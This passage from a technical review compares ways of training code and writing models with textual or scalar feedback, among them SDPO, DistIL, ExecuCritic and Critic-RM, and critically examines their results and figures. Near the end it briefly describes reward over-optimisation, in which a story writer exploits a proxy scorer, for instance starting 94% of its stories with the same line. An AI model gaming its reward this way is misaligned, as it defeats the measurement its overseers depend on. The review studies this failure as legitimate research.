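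*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that execution feedback did not help SDPO on KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU programs. The feedback, included in the self-teacher's prompt, described whether the program compiled, whether it was correct and how fast it ran. SDPO scored 26.3% with this feedback and 30.4% with only the task prompt. Scores varied widely between runs, but the version without feedback scored higher in all three. KernelBench measures speed as well as correctness, so the numerical reward already carried more information than a pass/fail result.

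Shorter answers may be another warning sign. On the science and tool-use tasks, SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's, with fewer phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait". Hübotter and colleagues describe this as more efficient reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) give a less favourable explanation in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, which found that self-distillation lowered performance in mathematics by up to 40%. A self-teacher that already has the solution expresses less doubt, and the student learns to do the same. On unfamiliar problems, expressing doubt helps a model find mistakes and try a different approach.

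Robert and Qader (2026) review self-distillation for mathematics in *One Symptom, Three Levers* and name the narrowing range of reasoning paths as its main failure. Adhinarta and colleagues' finding of fewer distinct programs looks like the same problem in code. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) reports a related failure in search agents, where the self-teacher was often better than the student but the student did not reliably learn from it.

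### Distributional DAgger and a different loss

Part of the difficulty may lie in SDPO's loss. In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (June 2026), Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad prove that training towards a better self-teacher with this kind of loss can make the coder worse. A small example with invented probabilities shows how. It has three possible programs, with the share of tests passed as the reward. The last two columns apply one step of the idealised update that the paper analyses, with a step size of 0.1:

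| Program | Reward | Coder | Self-teacher | After a step with SDPO's loss | After a step with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests | 1 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Passes half | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Passes none | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Average reward | | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The self-teacher almost never writes the program that passes half the tests. SDPO's loss depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the coder's and the self-teacher's probabilities, so training sharply lowers the coder's probability of writing this program. Most of the lost probability goes to the program that passes no tests, because the coder already wrote it four times as often as the correct one. The coder's average reward therefore falls, even though the self-teacher is much better than the coder.

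Agrawal and colleagues' method, DistIL, replaces this loss with forward cross-entropy, which makes each token more likely in proportion to the probability the self-teacher gives it. They prove that a small enough step improves the average reward if the self-teacher is better than the coder, the coder can represent the change, and the distribution of partial programs stays fixed. The name refers to DAgger, an older method in which an expert shows what it would have done in each situation the learner reached.

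DistIL also changes how credit is assigned to earlier tokens. SDPO compares the coder and the self-teacher one token at a time. If the coder's first line starts an unsuitable algorithm, the two may not diverge until much later, and SDPO then doesn't penalize the first line. DistIL adds a penalty to each token based on the average cross-entropy at later positions.

With Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, DistIL solved 48.2% of the problems, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. The experiment used public tests for training and private tests for evaluation, as SDPO did, so it has the same weakness and does not show whether the new loss helps on unseen problems. The theory does not show this either, because it concerns reward on the training tasks.

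### RLTF and feedback-conditional policies

Two related methods use prose from a critic or judge more directly, but their papers did not establish how well they work for code. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them, RLTF, on reasoning puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. It found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, with a critique in between, improved the second attempt but barely changed the first.

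RLTF's solution is to train the model to produce the revised answer directly from the original task. It scores each revision against the average score of the first attempts. Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct and all eight revisions are. Each revision then gets an advantage of +0.75, whereas comparing the revisions with one another would give them all zero. A second version of RLTF trains the model to predict the critique itself. Both versions beat ordinary GRPO on the tasks tested.

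In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model without using advantages. They place the feedback before the task in the prompt and train the model to write the answer that received it. For example, a program might follow the remark "correct but slow". When using the trained model, a person supplies the feedback they would like to give, such as "correct, efficient and compact". This *feedback-conditional policy* can learn from failed answers as well as successful ones. They report that it matched or surpassed GRPO in pilot experiments, but they use code only to illustrate the idea, with a function that flattens a list.

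### Token-level training from one bit

Token-level training does not require written feedback. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), He, Kaur and colleagues give the self-teacher only the coder's attempt and a stock phrase, which introduces a rewording of the answer if the attempt was correct and a fresh start if it was not. In the first phase, the model learns from its own successful revisions. In the second, as in SDPO, it learns to match the token probabilities it would give with its attempt and the phrase in its context.

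He and colleagues trained on problems from Codeforces and held out 500 others for testing. They also tested on LiveCodeBench:

| Training | Qwen3-4B, Codeforces | Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench | Olmo-3-7B, Codeforces | Olmo-3-7B, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 61.8 | 31.7 | 32.4 |
| GRPO | 52.2 | 62.6 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| First phase | 52.7 | 74.4 | 42.8 | 59.6 |
| Both phases | 56.1 | 82.6 | 43.5 | 57.8 |

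The full method beat GRPO in all four comparisons, by 3.9 to 20 points, using one bit of outside information per attempt. Much of the gain came from the first phase, which trains on complete revised answers without token-level advantages. The second phase raised Qwen3-4B's LiveCodeBench score by 8.2 points but lowered Olmo's by 1.8. The GRPO baseline used the same questions and a matched sampling budget, so these results measure efficiency at that budget. A longer GRPO run might narrow the gap, as it did in the SDPO replication.

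## ExecuCritic: the textual critic replaced by a scalar reward model

Text2Grad and SDPO give each token its own reward. ExecuCritic, a September 2026 preprint by Cao and He, instead uses a critic that gives each program a single number and writes a short diagnosis. In one experiment, Cao and He replaced this critic with a scalar reward model and kept the rest of the system. The ILF, CTRL and SCOPE experiments did not include this substitution.

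### How the coder and critic train together

The coder and the critic share one frozen network, Qwen3-8B in the main experiments. Each has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen ones. A supervised stage first teaches the coder to write code that runs. It also teaches the critic to write diagnoses, using a few thousand examples, some written by DeepSeek-V3.

Reinforcement learning then runs for 400 steps. For each task, the coder writes eight programs, a sandbox tests them, and the critic gives each one a score s, its estimated probability that the program passes. The critic updates first and the coder second, both on the same eight programs. The critic's loss has three parts:

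```
loss =  − log P(correct verdict)
        + 0.5 × max(0, 0.2 − (s_pass − s_fail))
        + 0.2 × (− log P(correct failure type))
```

The first part of the training loss teaches the critic to predict the test result. The second compares passing and failing programs for the same task and applies a penalty unless the passing program scores at least 0.2 higher. For example, scores of 0.7 and 0.6 give a penalty of 0.1 before weighting, while scores of 0.7 and 0.4 give none. The third part applies only to failed programs and trains the diagnosis to match one of seven labels taken from the execution record: syntax, import or API, type, assertion, timeout, runtime exception and unknown.

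After the supervised stage, only the third part of the loss trains the content of the diagnosis. Its labels are too broad to distinguish program A from program B in the digit-counting task, since both would count as assertion failures. The loss also doesn't measure whether a diagnosis helps the coder fix the program, which CTRL and SCOPE both rewarded.

### One group of programs

The critic's score enters the coder's training through the advantage:

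```
new advantage = A_i + α · ρ · S_i
```

A_i is the usual GRPO advantage from the test results. S_i is the critic's score for program i, standardised within the group in the same way. The weight α is 0.5, and ρ is the rank correlation between the test results and the critic's scores in that group, from −1 to 1. For a group of four programs with invented scores, ρ is 0.89:

| Test result | Critic's score | A_i | S_i | New advantage |
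|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.37 | +1.61 |
| Pass | 0.6 | +1.00 | +0.34 | +1.15 |
| Fail | 0.4 | −1.00 | −0.34 | −1.15 |
| Fail | 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.37 | −1.61 |

The critic ranks both passing programs above both failing ones, but ρ is below 1 because the test results contain ties and the scores do not. In a group of eight programs with a single pass, even a perfect ranking gives a ρ of only 0.58. The critic therefore has less influence on hard tasks, where few programs pass.

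The critic's scores add to the test results only by distinguishing the two passing programs from each other and the two failing programs from each other. The critic's loss does not train it to rank programs with the same test result, except through the failure labels. CodeScaler's training pairs had a similar gap.

The correlation prevents the critic's scores from counteracting the test results. If the critic reversed its four scores, S_i and ρ would both change sign, and the new advantages would be the same. But the passing program that the critic scored 0.1 would now get the largest reward, so a consistently wrong critic has as much influence as one that is right.

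Cao and He call this a calibrated advantage, but the formula measures ranking, not calibration. The experiments by Shum and colleagues could not separate these two properties.

Cao and He also attribute ExecuCritic's gains to better credit assignment. But ExecuCritic gives every token in a program the same advantage, so the update still doesn't locate the fault. In *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026) locate the fault without a critic. They run a failing program alongside a reference solution, find the first point where the two behave differently, and apply the advantage only to the tokens responsible. This raised pass@1 over GRPO by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 1.5 on MBPP, but training took 18% longer.

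### When every program fails

If all eight programs fail, every A_i is zero. The rank correlation ρ is then undefined, because calculating it means dividing by the spread of the test results, which is zero. Cao and He add a small constant to avoid division by zero when they standardise the rewards and scores, but they give no rule for ρ in this case.

Setting ρ to 0 would be the natural choice, and it fits the paper's statement that the method falls back towards ordinary training when the critic is unreliable. The group would then produce no update, as in GRPO. If ρ were set to 1 instead, the critic's scores would train the coder with no test result to check them against.

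The choice matters most on hard tasks, where many groups contain no passing program. If ρ is 0 in those groups, the critic adds nothing when pass/fail results are least informative. The same is true for groups in which all eight programs pass.

Written feedback can provide a training signal in such groups. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that compares two answers and explains its choice. When every judgement in a group is wrong, a second model lists what one of the judgements missed or misstated. The judge then tries again with this feedback, without being told which answer is better. If the new judgement is correct, it replaces the old one, so the group's rewards are no longer all equal. The method improved judges on seven benchmarks, but Li and colleagues did not use it to train a coder.

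### Results with and without the textual critic

The table gives average pass@1 over six coding benchmarks and the percentage of SWE-bench Lite issues resolved. The GRPO baseline trained on 16 programs per task, twice as many as ExecuCritic.

| Version | Average pass@1 | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on test results | 44.9 | 14.6 |
| Full ExecuCritic | 48.3 | 18.3 |
| Scalar reward model instead of the critic | 46.5 | 16.0 |
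| No critic term in the coder's advantage | 45.2 | 15.0 |
| ρ fixed at 1 | 46.0 | 15.8 |
| No pass/fail margin in the critic's loss | 46.3 | 16.1 |
| No diagnosis loss | 46.7 | 16.4 |
| Critic trained first, then the coder | 46.2 | 15.9 |
| One round at inference instead of three | 46.9 | 16.8 |

The full system's lead over GRPO persisted over three training runs. On the five benchmarks with repeated runs, the lead was 3.2 to 3.7 points, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

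Replacing the textual critic with a scalar reward model lowered the average score by 1.8 points and the SWE-bench Lite score by 2.3, or about seven issues out of 300. The scalar version kept nearly half of the average gain over GRPO. It might keep more with a stronger reward model, such as the one Zhu and colleagues built.

Cao and He report one figure for each ablation and no repeated runs. In the main comparison, scores on single benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.9 points between runs. A 1.8-point difference in the average is therefore probably real, but a difference of 0.2 or 0.4 could easily be due to chance. No independent group appears to have replicated the results.

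### Whether the diagnosis explains the gap

Cao and He note that removing the diagnosis loss reduces performance about as much as switching to the scalar model. They conclude that textual diagnosis matters when it is tied to the failure types found by execution.

But the critic trained without the diagnosis loss still writes text, and it beat the scalar version by only 0.2 points. The text therefore seems to add little unless the critic also learns the failure labels. A scalar reward model could learn them too, through a second output that predicts one of the seven types. Without a test of such a model, the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from writing a diagnosis and how much from training on more detailed labels.

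During training, the coder's update uses the test results and the critic's score, but not the text of its critique. The coder receives a critique only at inference, after the three programs that the critic ranked highest have all failed, so with a single round it never receives one.

The single-round version scored 46.9, above the scalar version's 46.5, even though the scalar version presumably had all three rounds. Some of the textual critic's advantage may therefore come from its scores being better than the reward model's. The version trained without a critic term scored only 0.3 points above GRPO, although it apparently kept the critic's ranking and written feedback at inference, which suggests the same.

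Two further rounds added 1.4 points to the full system. The text could have directly contributed at most this much, and the gain also includes the benefit of up to 16 more programs and six more test runs. A control that repeated the rounds without showing the critique would separate the two effects, but the ablations don't include one.

The diagnosis could also improve the score, because the critic is supposed to write it before the verdict and so can reason first. However, Cao and He say that scoring a program takes a single forward pass, while writing a diagnosis takes one pass per token. If the critic skips the diagnosis when it ranks programs, the text cannot affect the ranking.

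Compared with GRPO, ExecuCritic reduced import and API errors by 34% and runtime exceptions by 28%, but assertion failures and deep logic errors by only about 17%. This pattern fits the idea that failure labels help, since a label such as "wrong import" nearly identifies the repair, whereas "assertion failure" indicates little more than a wrong answer. The breakdown doesn't include the scalar version, which might show the same pattern.

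### The calibration results

Cao and He also measured how well each scorer predicted test results. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of passing and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better for the first two measures, and higher is better for the rest.

| Scorer | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC (%) | Rank correlation | Failure-type F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
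| Prompted critic, no training | 0.213 | 0.246 | 60.4 | 0.31 | 38.2 |
| Textual critic trained separately | 0.124 | 0.184 | 67.5 | 0.52 | 53.0 |
| Scalar reward model | 0.108 | 0.171 | 68.9 | 0.54 | – |
| Textual critic trained with the coder | 0.061 | 0.137 | 72.8 | 0.71 | 64.6 |

The scalar model did slightly better than the separately trained textual critic on all four measures they share, so writing text did not by itself improve scores. The textual critic did better than the scalar model only when trained alongside the coder.

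Cao and He do not say whether the scalar model also trained alongside the coder. They say only that it replaces the textual diagnosis and had the same base network, prompts and token budget. If it did not train with the coder, the 1.8-point gap mixes the effect of text with the effect of joint training. When they trained the textual critic first and the coder afterwards, the result was 46.2, slightly below the scalar version.

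Some figures in the calibration table are also doubtful. The AUC values for the three textual critics are identical to those reported for a different task, deciding which generated tests to trust. They also don't fit the rank correlations. If every program has a different score, an AUC of 72.8% allows a rank correlation of at most about 0.40 with pass/fail results on the same programs, but the table gives 0.71. The two measures could differ this much if one was calculated within tasks and the other across them, but the paper doesn't describe such a difference.

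### Which tests the system runs

The paper defines one test procedure, which runs a task's hidden tests, and uses it to check programs at inference. If these tests also grade the final answer, ExecuCritic can try up to nine programs against them, and its 48.3 would not be pass@1 in the usual sense. By contrast, CTRL's critic and coder received no test results at inference.

The baselines appear to have had the same allowance. Cao and He report average pass rates for fixed numbers of test runs per task, and the figures for eight runs match those in the main comparison:

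| Method | 2 runs | 4 runs | 8 runs | 24 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained coder, best-of-N by testing | 40.9 | 42.6 | 44.3 | 45.4 |
| GRPO coder | 43.2 | 44.1 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| ExecuCritic | 45.8 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 48.7 |

ExecuCritic with two test runs beats the GRPO coder with 24, so extra access to the tests doesn't explain its lead. But the budget counts only test runs, and ExecuCritic writes eight programs for every three it tests. The comparison also leaves out the scalar version, so it doesn't show whether a scalar model could do as well with the same number of runs.

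The GRPO coder gained only 1.8 points when it could check 24 programs instead of two. If the programs were different and it checked them against the grading tests, it should have solved many more problems. In the ACECODER experiments, picking the best of 64 programs every time nearly doubled Llama's score. So either the tests run at inference were not the ones used for grading, or the coder's programs were very similar. According to the paper, the coder always took its most likely next token on these benchmarks, which would normally produce the same program every time.

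### Writing a critique before giving a score

Writing a critique first can also help a reward model produce a better score, even if no one reads the critique. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* with Critic-RM, a reward model that writes a critique of an answer, then takes both as input and returns a real-valued score.

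The model was built from Llama-3.1-70B, which wrote ten critiques of each answer in the training data and gave each answer a score from 1 to 10. The training set kept only pairs in which the answer people preferred also had the higher average score. The model then combined or ranked its own critiques to produce the final training examples. Training began with critique writing and shifted towards predicting preferences, because reward models tend to overfit if they train on the same preferences for long.

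The table shows accuracy in choosing the better of two answers. RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety, and CrossEval has a separate coding category. CLoud is an earlier model that also writes a critique before its score. All four models used the same base model and preference data:

| Reward model | RewardBench | CrossEval coding |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scalar model | 86.4 | 70.8 |
| CLoud | 87.6 | 71.7 |
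| Critic-RM, critiques summarised | 89.6 | 72.4 |
| Critic-RM, critiques ranked | 90.5 | 73.3 |

On coding, the two versions of Critic-RM beat the scalar model by 1.6 and 2.5 points. Most of the RewardBench gain came from safety, where accuracy rose by more than ten points. Accuracy on reasoning, the category that includes code, rose by 0.9 and 2.6 points. Removing the filter on the training pairs lowered accuracy, so some of the improvement may come from cleaner data.

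The critiques were also useful for correcting code. When Llama-3.1-8B revised its code using them, its accuracy was 81.9% with critiques from the summarising version, 78.4% with those from the ranking version and 76.9% with those from the original 70B model. Yu and colleagues also used Critic-RM for best-of-16 selection, but did not train a coder on its scores.

Other comparisons give mixed results. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons before choosing scored 74.1% on the code part of RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark, where the previous best was 63%. *Think Twice* (2025) found that models which critique before scoring did not consistently beat scalar ones. Models that reasoned at greater length did better on average, but only above about 14 billion parameters. One with 7 billion scored below even weak scalar models. These comparisons involve different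 base models and training data, so they are weaker evidence than the Critic-RM experiment.

Reading the score from a probability or a separate output also avoids the coarse ratings that Paul and colleagues blamed for the poor results of text-writing judges.

### Expert feedback with and without the words

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not show how reliable a reward model will remain during training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this with creative writing instead of code. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, using 500 training prompts. Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert, writing a critique of each story and then giving it a score out of 100.

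Using the expert to grade every story would be expensive, so they trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B as a *proxy* to grade stories during reinforcement learning. They updated the proxy with new expert feedback as the writer changed. One version learned to reproduce both the expert's critique and its score, starting with 20,000 graded stories and receiving 10,000 more after every 800 steps. Another version received the same amount of data without the critiques and learned to predict the score directly.

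Training the writer with the proxy that had learned from full critiques worked as well as training it directly on the expert's scores, which had raised the writer's score by 39 points. With the scalar-only proxy, the writer began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update. Each update brought the proxy's scores back into line with the expert's, but the agreement soon collapsed again as the writer changed.

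Two smaller experiments separated the critique from the score. In both, the proxy saw the expert's feedback while it wrote example gradings, then learned to produce those gradings without it, a technique similar to the one CTRL used in its first stage. The proxy recovered about 80% of the possible improvement whether the feedback included the expert's score or only the critique. The critiques therefore contained most of what the proxy needed to learn.

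As in ExecuCritic, the model being trained received only a number, not the written feedback, which improved the scorer. The text-trained proxy also reasoned before giving each score, while the scalar proxy answered immediately, so the extra computation may explain some of the difference. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and stories have no tests to constrain a proxy's scores, as test results do in ExecuCritic.

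In image generation, *RationalRewards* (2026) similarly reports that quality fell while scalar rewards kept rising, and that a reward model which wrote a critique before scoring gave better results.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a larger study of creative writing, found evidence against reasoning before the verdict. It trained judges to choose the better of two stories, some by reasoning first and others by giving only the answer. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size tested. But writers trained on the answer-only judges' choices were rated higher in seven of eight matched comparisons.

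The judges also differed in training, with the reasoning judges learning through GRPO and the answer-only judges by imitating correct answers. The model that rated the final stories was an answer-only judge from the same family, so it may have favoured writers trained by similar judges. A different model preferred the answer-only side's stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to settle the question.

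High ratings could also hide obvious over-optimisation. In one setting, when the writer trained with an answer-only judge had its highest rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line.
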